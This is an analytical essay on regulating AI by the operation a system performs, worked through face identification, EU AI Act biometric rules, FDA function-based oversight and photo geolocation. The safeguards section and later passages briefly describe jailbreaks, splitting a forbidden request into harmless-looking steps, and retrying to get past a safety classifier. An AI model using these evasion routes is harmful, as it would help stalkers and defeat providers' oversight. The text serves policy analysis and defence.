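# Regulating AI by the Operation It Performs Instead of by the Model

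## What a rule about AI can attach to

Regulating AI by operation means writing a rule that covers only one specific thing an AI system does. An operation turns an input into a result, such as a photo of a face into a name, or a description of a software flaw into working exploit code. Older AI products mostly performed one operation each, so a rule about the product was also a rule about the operation. But a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test without retraining. The few operations that worry lawmakers run on the same trained parameters as thousands of harmless ones.

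Legal texts often blur the difference between a model and a system, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. Filters and tools such as web search belong to the system. The law also distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses the system under its own authority.

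Liability can depend on the distinction between a model and a system. Clearview AI, a US company, built a face recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that outcome mainly to differences in privacy law, so the company's argument probably did not decide it. Still, a company can try such an argument when a rule is vague about what it applies to.

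### One photo, five kinds of rule

Suppose a passenger on a train photographs a stranger, uploads the picture to a chatbot and asks who it is.

A rule can attach to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, offers sample wording that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. Such a developer might have to report periodically whether it has discovered major new capabilities in its models, and what precautions it takes. If naming faces counted as a major new capability, the developer would report it to the government. The passenger might still get the name, and a small firm that sold only face search would not have to report anything.

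A rule can attach to the model, usually based on how much computing power was used to train it. SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and cost at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

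A rule that attaches to the system covers the finished product, including the model and its tools. A chatbot can name the person in a photo because the model learned a well-known face in training, or because a tool searched the web for matching pictures. Testing the model alone would miss the web search, so the provider would have to test the model and tools together, and test again after adding a tool.

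Whether a rule about a sector or purpose applies depends on what the AI's answer is used for. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, covered AI that could materially affect a person's access to such things as a job, a loan or health care. It would have required developers, distributors and all but small business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The chatbot does exactly the same thing for an employer who runs applicants' photos through it as it does for the passenger, but only the employer would have had to write these documents.

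Finally, the rule can attach to the operation. It could bar any AI system from finding out who an unknown person is by comparing that person's face with many stored records, except for listed purposes. This operation is called identification, as distinct from verification, which compares one face with one record, as a phone does when it unlocks. The provider would have to keep the chatbot from identifying the stranger for the passenger, but could still let it describe the stranger's coat or translate the sign behind them. The provider of a tiny face-search app would have the same duty. The rule would still need careful drafting, for example to settle whether a chatbot identifies a face when it reads the stranger's name off a conference badge.

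Laws mix these targets. The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to an operation, inferring emotions, but only in certain settings.

### Companies, models or uses

The case for regulating uses of AI instead of models starts with how little a general model's uses have in common. Older decision software raised much the same worries about fairness and due process whether it scored borrowers or tenants, so one set of rules could cover it. A general model can screen tenants and also write a children's story, which raises unrelated worries, such as whether it suits the child's age and whose work it copies. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that what all the uses share is technical properties such as model size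 and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Rules based on them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on use cases and their impact.

They add that someone who evaluates a single-task system knows what it is supposed to do, can bound the inputs, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A general model offers no such target. This seems to favour rules on operations at least as much as rules on uses, because fixing one operation gives the evaluator something definite to test again.

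Ball and Ramakrishnan also think models are bad targets for regulation, mainly because the technology changes too fast for the thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Models of this kind improve when they use more computing power while answering, which a threshold on training compute does not count. Training compute is also hard to count. Two states could differ on whether to include the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or the compute used to produce synthetic training data, and so disagree about whether their laws cover the same model.

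Critics of use-based rules argue partly that such rules are more burdensome than their advocates admit. HB 1709 defined a decision so broadly that an employer who posted a job advertisement on social media, or had a chatbot help draft it, could conceivably have owed the state an impact assessment. Legislators would also have to foresee which uses of AI will be risky, even as new uses keep appearing. And some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users are in a poor position to notice, so a rule that puts duties on them accomplishes little.

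Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objects to regulating use on grounds of liberty. Mowshowitz argues that whoever regulates use must check on everyone's use of everything, and expects this to lead naturally to universal surveillance. A lab can handle a rule about the technology on its own, which leaves users free. Ball quoted and answered this argument in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional from the day in May 2024 when OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o. Ball would regulate conduct, because fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, and existing law mostly covers it already. During the presentation, an OpenAI researcher turned on a phone camera and asked the model to guess the researcher's emotional state, which it did. Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces, even though people lawfully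 read one another's faces all the time.

That is a fair criticism of the emotion ban, but it applies poorly to the photo on the train. A bystander may lawfully try to recognise a stranger but will nearly always fail, so lawmakers never had to deal with people who could do it reliably. A machine with access to enough pictures may succeed. Somebody has to decide whether that new ability is acceptable, because treating the machine as we treat people doesn't answer the question.

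Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, by analogy with banks. US law regulates drugs product by product, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill riskier. It regulates many financial firms as firms, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. In their view, a frontier developer is more like a bank. It may let a foreign power steal an algorithmic secret, fail to vet a saboteur, or run a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and a rule about the properties of individual models would miss much of that.

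They consider two objections. The first is that developers might split their spending among shell companies to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that only five to ten US firms are at the frontier anyway. The second is that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers far below any such threshold, and they concede that they have no very good answer to it.

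Their paper explicitly excludes narrow systems such as face recognition and does not propose regulating only companies, so it conflicts less with rules on single operations than it may seem to. A company-level rule is a good way for a government to find out what a developer's models can do, but the $1 billion trigger leaves open which of those things the models may do, and for whom.

### What a rule on one operation needs

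In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general model to a Swiss army knife and look at how societies govern knives. Rules can apply to the design (switchblades), the place (aircraft cabins), the person (a surgeon's licence) or the procedure (hospitals count their instruments so that none is left inside a patient), with criminal law as a backstop. They conclude that no single prescriptive rule will suit multifunctional AI. They also doubt that performance standards or liability will work much better, because monitoring and enforcement are so hard. They would rather require developers and users to manage their own risks.

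The comparison with knives breaks down because a provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can intervene in each request. Nobody is in a position to intervene each time someone uses a knife, so knife law cannot stop a particular cut.

A rule on a single operation has several attractions. It can be narrow, since a ban on identifying strangers need not affect people who use AI to translate letters. It can also remain applicable as models change. A compute threshold can miss a small model trained with a new method, whereas a ban on writing protocols for dangerous pathogens would cover that model too. Finally, the rule would bind specialised and general models alike when they perform the same operation. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) criticises the AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones, as if a general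 practitioner had more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist.

A rule about operations needs three things, the first of which is a definition of the operation. To show how hard it is to define a use case, El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask whether a language model that translates messages on a social media platform is being used for "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". Operations have the same problem. A description that is too general covers harmless activity, and one that is too technical covers everything a language model does, since it only ever predicts the next token. Describing an operation by its input and result helps, but users can split an operation into smaller requests. The passenger might ask which company uses that uniform, then which branch is nearest to that station, then who appears on the branch's staff page, without ever asking the chatbot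 to match a face.

Someone must also be able to detect the operation, which raises Mowshowitz's objection again. To detect a request for a stranger's name, the provider's software has to read every request. This is less intrusive than having an official read them, but a narrow rule may still depend on very broad inspection.

Someone must also be able to stop the operation. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so no provider is in a position to intervene. Rules of this kind don't cover some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, such as a stolen algorithm or a badly vetted employee, because these are not operations that an AI system performs.

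### Medical software, function by function

US medical-device law has used a similar unit, the function, since 2016. Section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that combine device functions with other software functions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not regulate the other functions as devices, though it may assess how they affect the device function. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

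Small differences determine which software functions the FDA oversees. The agency's current guidance on software that advises clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets four statutory criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), illustrates the criteria with pairs of examples. In one pair, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a function that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider. The FDA does oversee the same function if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a clinician under time pressure is more likely to rely on the software.

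General models are hard to fit into this scheme. The FDA advises manufacturers to separate a product's device function from its other functions, as far as possible, in architecture, code and data, but there is no obvious way to do this within a language model. UpDoc, a company with an FDA-cleared diabetes app, instead uses a fixed algorithm for insulin dosing and a language model for conversation, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

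Chatbots have no such division. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that OpenAI means ChatGPT Health to stop short of formal diagnoses. Martin's *AI in Medicine* (2026) still calls it an unregulated medical device, because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 proposes to rate generative functions by what they do, from informing a user to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of an error. The agency would evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it left open which functions are devices at all. Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's concession that the range of possible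 inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing. Regulating by function is established law, but the FDA has yet to settle how to apply it to a general model.

### Where a provider can stop an operation

In the photo example, suppose the law forbids naming strangers. The provider can act at several layers, and each can fail in a different way.

A rule can apply to the training data. If a developer removes pictures whose captions name private people, the model learns fewer faces, and no prompt can bring out what it never learned. But data useful for a forbidden operation are usually useful for permitted ones too, and filtering the data doesn't stop a search tool from fetching the name from outside the model.

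In refusal training, which comes later, the developer trains the model on many example requests to decline the forbidden ones. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop. Coglianese and Crum note that a few cleverly worded prompts are sometimes enough. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests.

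A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and flags those that belong to the restricted operation. Because it is separate, the provider can improve it without changing the main model and can set how readily it flags requests. Some providers block a band of requests that are probably harmless, known as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The provider may refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers it.

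Tool permissions restrict the system around the model. A chatbot without access to a face-search service cannot query one, however the user words the request. These permissions are probably the most dependable layer where they apply, but they cannot prevent operations that need no tool, such as writing a dangerous text.

A provider that monitors after the fact searches its logs for accounts that keep asking for names and closes those accounts, but by then it has already given out some names. Whether that is tolerable depends on the operation. A provider can cut off a serial stalker after the third request, but giving out even one complete weapon recipe may be intolerable.

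Verified access makes permission depend on who the user is instead of what the user wants. A team that searches for missing people could prove its identity and purpose, then use an operation that the provider blocks for everyone else. This suits dual-use operations, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, but its effectiveness depends on how well users are vetted.

Of the safeguards on an open-weight model, only data filtering and refusal training affect the parameters that people download. The others are part of the system that the provider runs, and anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

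### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier errs when it flags a harmless exchange (a false positive) or misses a harmful one (a false negative). On a hypothetical day, users send a chatbot 100,000 photos, each with a question, and 1,000 of the questions ask for a stranger's name.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a stranger's name | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
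| Harmless | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 900 of 2,880, or about 31 percent. The classifier wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless exchanges, but harmless exchanges are so much more common that they make up more than two thirds of what it flags.

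Precision falls further when the targeted questions are rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 questions asked for a name, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 90 of them and flag 1,998 harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 4 percent. The provider can raise the classifier's threshold for flagging a question, which usually raises precision but lowers recall.

A recall of 90 percent also gives less protection against a persistent user than it seems to. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A user can reuse a wording that works, and a provider that monitors accounts as well as single messages can close an account long before the tenth try.

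## Faces: confirming an identity and finding one

Unlocking a phone with a face (verification) and naming a stranger from a photo (identification) often use the same software, but the EU's AI Act treats them very differently. Faces are therefore a good first test of whether a law can restrict one operation without restricting a closely related one.

### How software matches two faces

Face-matching software first locates the face in a photo and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The developer has trained the network to produce similar templates for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people. The software calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

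The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of such software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on those tests, gives results for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photos, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 produced scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

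Whoever runs the system sets the threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The scores mean little outside the product that produced them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that some developers score matches from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a score is not the probability that two photos show the same person.

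Verification runs the comparison once, against the record of the person the user claims to be. Identification usually runs the same comparison against every record in a database and sorts the results by score. The same network can do both without retraining. Banning the trained model would therefore also ban phone unlocking, so a rule meant only for identification has to refer to something outside the model, such as the database or the role of the person whose face is being compared.

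### The arithmetic of a search

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people wrongly produces a match. If N such comparisons are independent, the chance that none produces a false match is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks iPhones. At that rate, searching a database for someone who is not in it would give these results:

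| Records searched (N) | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A false match rate of one in a million, which is excellent for unlocking a phone, would almost certainly produce at least one wrong name in a search of ten million records, and would produce ten on average. To reduce the chance of any wrong name to 1 percent, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion, and the stricter threshold would miss more of the people who are in the database.

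Even a small database can produce mostly false alerts if enough people walk past the camera. Grother imagines a casino that compares each visitor with 500 known cheats. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino wrongly flags about five. If the system also catches one real cheat that day, five of the six alerts are wrong.

The two operations also differ in who suffers from a mistake. Almost everyone who asks a phone or a pharmacy's system to verify them is telling the truth, so the usual error is that the system fails to recognise them and they have to type a code. A watchlist camera scans people who never asked to be checked, and because almost none of them are on the watchlist, the usual error is to wrongly match a bystander.

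The formula assumes one false match rate for everybody, but at a single threshold one algorithm tested by NIST confused Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. It also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, but some developers adjust each score based on the rest of the database, or build an index so that the software compares the face with only some of the records. With some of these products, the rate of false alarms barely rises as the database grows. A regulator therefore can't reliably work out a search product's error rate from its one-to-one results, and has to test the search itself.

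### What NIST's tests find

Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gives one-to-one matching results from August 2020. On visa photos, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million, the best algorithms missed between 0.25 and 0.35 percent of true matches. Algorithms have improved a good deal since then, and the remaining misses come largely from very poor photos, injuries, children's faces and long gaps between pictures.

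One-to-many matching is harder but has also become very accurate. In a NIST test reported in February 2023, the leading algorithm correctly matched 99.88 percent of searches against 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

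Grother put his 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with later snapshots of himself. The algorithms ranked him first even from a 2014 photo in full profile. According to Grother, a leading algorithm always finds a person who is in the database if the stored photo is not too old and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality, though twins remain a problem.

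These conditions exclude many people. Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm searched 1.6 million border photos for people whose stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. It missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men.

False matches vary even more. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database returns a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or about four in ten searches. Part of the gap arose because the test database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. But with another algorithm on the same database, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. A law that only permits or forbids face search treats both algorithms alike.

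### The AI Act's line

Article 3 of the AI Act defines both operations. Biometric identification means automatically recognising human features to establish a person's identity, by comparing their biometric data with a database of other individuals' data. Biometric verification is a one-to-one check against data the person provided earlier. The Act's main restrictions apply to a narrower category, remote biometric identification systems, which identify people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance".

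Annex III of the Act lists these remote systems as high-risk. It leaves out systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that a specific person is who he or she claims to be. According to the part of the preamble on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, these verification systems are excluded because they are likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote identification may process the biometric data of many people who take no active part. Under the recital, remote identification systems should also be defined by their function, whatever technology or type of biometric data they use.

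The word "sole" matters because the two operations share so much software. An employer may store face templates of its staff to open the office door. If the system is also meant to search those templates for a face from a protest, opening the door is no longer its sole purpose and the exclusion no longer applies.

High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a remote identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The requirement is sensible given the arithmetic above, but it is not yet in force because the EU has postponed the duties for the systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027.

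The legal distinction does not quite match the mathematical one between one-to-one and one-to-many comparison. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance places unlocking a phone, logging in to an online exam and checking a driver's fingerprint against an ID card outside the high-risk category. It also excludes a "smart corridor" that compares everyone walking into a concert with a database of registered visitors, because those visitors signed up and take an active part. The corridor still performs a one-to-many search, and its error rate can grow with the database.

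A camera used to find banned fans at a stadium entrance is a harder example. The Commission puts this outside the category too, since visitors must step in front of the camera to get in. But as in Grother's casino, nearly everyone scanned is innocent, and the people wrongly flagged never claimed an identity. Recital 17's reason for excluding verification therefore fits this example poorly.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights groups, had warned about this blurring while the Act was still a draft. According to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*, EDRi complained that vendors say "authentication" when their products perform identification. EDRi also suggested calling remote identification many-to-many matching, because a camera that looks for one person has to scan every passer-by.

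### The ban on live police use

Article 5(1)(h) goes further than the high-risk rules by banning law enforcement from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Identification is real-time if the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Under recital 17, police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay.

The ban has exceptions. Police may use live identification where strictly necessary to search for missing people or for victims of particular crimes, such as abduction and trafficking. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious offence, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law. A court or independent authority must approve the use beforehand, except in an emergency, when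 police must request approval within 24 hours. These exceptions apply in a member state only after it passes a law allowing them.

Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the exceptions will work differently between countries. Member states define rape differently, for instance, and Italy has not written all international crimes into its criminal code, so the same search could be legal in one country and banned in another. They also find the term "specifically targeted individual" too vague. In a terrorist emergency, the police may not know whom they are looking for and could search for people who are not suspects.

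The ban in Article 5(1)(h) does not cover shops or other private companies. A supermarket that scans its customers is still subject to the high-risk rules and to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the exemption leaves a gap if the concern is harm to bystanders. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, saying the chain's system had generated thousands of false matches.

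### Identification after the event

Critics object most to the different rules for live and recorded footage. Police who run a face from last month's recording through a database are using a high-risk system, but not a banned one. They can seek approval up to 48 hours after the search without showing urgency, and they need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time. EDRi sees no real difference for human rights between live and later identification, and thinks later identification can do more harm. Giannini and Tas argue that it can because police searching afterwards have more footage and more time, and because people may stay away from a demonstration if they fear being identified months later.

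The reply in the Act's preamble is that live identification can affect much of the population and make people feel constantly watched. Its effects are also immediate, which leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match before an officer acts on it. Searches of recordings are also limited, since Article 26(10) forbids police to use them in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat or a missing person.

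Time for checking is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Investigators often run searches with no threshold at all, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all eight are innocent. The investigator then has to reject every one of them, and as Grother notes, software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after searches of this kind pointed to the wrong man, even though both investigations had time for checks.

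The critics' point about scale is stronger, but it depends on how police search. Looking up one burglar's face from one recording is very different from scanning a whole street, while running all the footage of a demonstration through a database is much the same as scanning the crowd live. The most important distinction is therefore probably between targeted and untargeted searches. Article 26(10) makes that distinction for recordings, and if courts enforce it strictly, much of the critics' objection no longer applies.

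### Illinois and China

Other laws also restrict verification. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, requires a private company to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry, whatever it plans to do with the scan. People can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

Both operations have led to large cases. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed without proof of further harm against the amusement park company Six Flags, which had taken a teenager's thumbprint to check a season pass. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle claims over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos. The legislature reasoned that people can change a stolen identity number but not their faces, and this applies to a template however its holder uses it. But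 the law exempts government agencies, so it does not restrict the police searches that most worried European lawmakers.

China's measures on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, also cover verifying and identifying people. Their most distinctive rule bars an organisation from making face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. A housing estate that could issue key cards, for example, can't require residents to scan their faces. Cameras that recognise faces in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Organisations that store the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

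In Europe, the GDPR has some of the same effects, since even unlocking a phone with a face generally requires informed consent. The AI Act adds rules that distinguish operations by their likely harm. These rules are narrower than the one in Illinois and interfere less with harmless products, but somebody has to decide which operation a system performs. This is usually feasible for a camera on a stadium wall.

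### Chatbots that can see

A general-purpose model that accepts images is harder to classify. The police ban does not apply to a train passenger who asks a chatbot to name a stranger from a photo, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The provider gets no such exemption, but whether its chatbot is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it for. A provider that forbids face identification in its terms probably stays out of Annex III, even if the model can identify faces.

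Connecting a chatbot to tools can change how it is classified. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if it is intended to identify people by comparing their picture with indexed pictures from the internet. If a provider connected a chatbot to such an index for that purpose, the chatbot would be a remote identification system.

A model may also recognise a face that it learned in training, without searching anything. The Act's definition of biometric identification requires a comparison with a reference database, and a trained model has no list of records to compare with. The Commission's guidance accepts that a database can be "a transformation of biometric template(s)", so one could argue that trained parameters qualify, but the text does not settle the question. If the argument fails, then even though the passenger gets the same result, a model that names a celebrity from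 its training is not performing biometric identification under the Act.

Reading a name off a badge is clearly outside the definition, since it uses no biometric data. Working out where a photo was taken is also clearly outside it, even if the location leads to the person.

Verification is just as hard to define. Suppose the passenger uploads two photos, one of the stranger and one from a dating profile, and asks whether they show the same person. This is a one-to-one comparison, but the stranger has not claimed to be anyone and is not trying to unlock anything. A program could also ask the chatbot the same question 10,000 times, with a different profile each time, and keep the best match, which is a search, as the arithmetic showed. A provider that permits the single comparison has to watch for repetition if it wants to prevent identification.

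### What the Commission expects of providers

The Commission published guidelines on the Act's banned practices on 4 February 2025. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines address general-purpose systems directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the bans apply to any AI system, whether its purpose is specific or general, and a provider must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a banned way. This duty applies to the system rather than the underlying model.

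According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, exclude banned practices in their terms of use, and give customers clear instructions. They should also act on misuse they learn of, for example because the system runs on their own platform. The Commission does not expect providers to monitor everything their customers do. A refusal trained into the model fits these expectations well, because it works without anyone at the provider reading the conversation.

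However, the guidelines have less effect on naming people than they seem to, because the ban on live identification covers only use, and only by law enforcement. The other bans in Article 5, including those that lawmakers added in 2026 on sexual images of real people, also cover selling a system. If a police officer pointed a phone at a crowd and had a chatbot match the faces to a database, the officer's force would be breaking the rule, but the provider probably would not.

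A chatbot that guessed a stranger's politics from a portrait could cause its provider more legal trouble than one that gave the stranger's name, because Article 5 forbids selling or using systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Fines for banned practices run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement under them.

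### Refusing to name people

Providers were restricting the operation before the Act required anything of them. In September 2023 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The company had tested whether the model would name people in photos of celebrities, members of Congress, and OpenAI employees, who stood in for private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98 percent of these requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to zero.

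The second figure is as important as the first, because if 1,000 users ask for a stranger's name and the model refuses 98 percent of them, 20 still get an answer. Zero accuracy means the answers in OpenAI's tests were wrong, which protects the person in the photo but could send a harasser after somebody else. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on a model that is now three years old, so the results are weak evidence about a current system that can search the web.

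In instructions published in 2024, Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind". Claude could discuss a person the user named but was not to confirm that this was the person in the picture. This rule was broader than the AI Act's because it blocked one-to-one comparisons as well as identification, while the Act mostly does not restrict verification. The broader rule is reasonable for a chatbot, which has only a photo and what the uploader says about it. It cannot know that the person pictured has asked to be recognised, as a bank does when it verifies a customer.

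Restrictions on identifying faces also affect people with good reasons to ask about them. In July 2023 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who had used OpenAI's model, through the app Be My Eyes, to learn what people in pictures looked like. One day the app stopped describing faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen wanted the information a sighted person gets by looking. Describing a face is a different operation from naming its owner, but the safeguard had blocked both.

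## Locating a person from photos and scattered clues

A chatbot that refuses to name a stranger in a photo may still be able to work out where the photo was taken, which can be as useful as a name to someone trying to find that person. "Locating a person" can mean three different operations, and a general model can perform only some of them by itself.

A model needs only the picture to work out where a photo was taken. It compares the road markings, plants, buildings and signs with what it learned in training. Finding someone's home address from posts and public records also takes inference, such as guessing the district from a complaint about a tram line, but the address itself usually has to come from a data source such as a property register or a people-search site. Tracking a device depends almost entirely on data, because a model can't deduce where a phone is now unless the phone, its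 network or an app reports a position.

A provider can therefore prevent live tracking by not connecting its model to any location feed, and can make address searches harder by restricting web search. It has no similar control for photos, because a model locates a stranger's balcony with the same knowledge it uses to answer geography homework. A model without a location feed can also still give advice on tracking. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that manipulative prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims.

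### How precisely models place a photo

In the online game GeoGuessr, players look at Google Street View images and mark on a map where they think they are. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 42 rounds from the game's world championship finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. The conditions differed, since the finalists had one minute and a map, and the models had up to 40 steps but no map.

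The benchmark calculates points with a formula that earlier researchers and players worked out from the game:

S(d) = 5000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. The best model's average score corresponds to a miss of 207 km, and the finalists' to 70 km. The formula hardly distinguishes between good guesses. A guess 5 km off scores 4,983 points and one 500 metres off scores 4,998, but the extra accuracy matters a great deal to a person who doesn't want to be found.

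Investigators at Bellingcat, a group that checks images from wars and other events, tested how precisely models could locate 52 photos that had never appeared online (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot reliably. The test was a response to Anthropic, which had said in September that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at placing outdoor photos, based on a comparison with GeoGuessr players. Both findings can be true, because a model can beat nearly everyone at finding the region and still fail to find the exact spot.

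*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) focused on the kind of picture people post of themselves, which neither earlier test did. It gave 500 iPhone photos taken in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, to 13 models and 268 people with little experience of the task. GPT-5 came within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) of the true location on 17.4 percent of the photos, compared with 6.0 percent for the people. The models relied on clues such as street signs, licence plates and rubbish bins. They were less accurate on photos of private homes, the most sensitive pictures, than on photos of people in public places. These were models from 2025, and specialised tools can now locate indoor photos too. *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, 2026) describes one that could help police.

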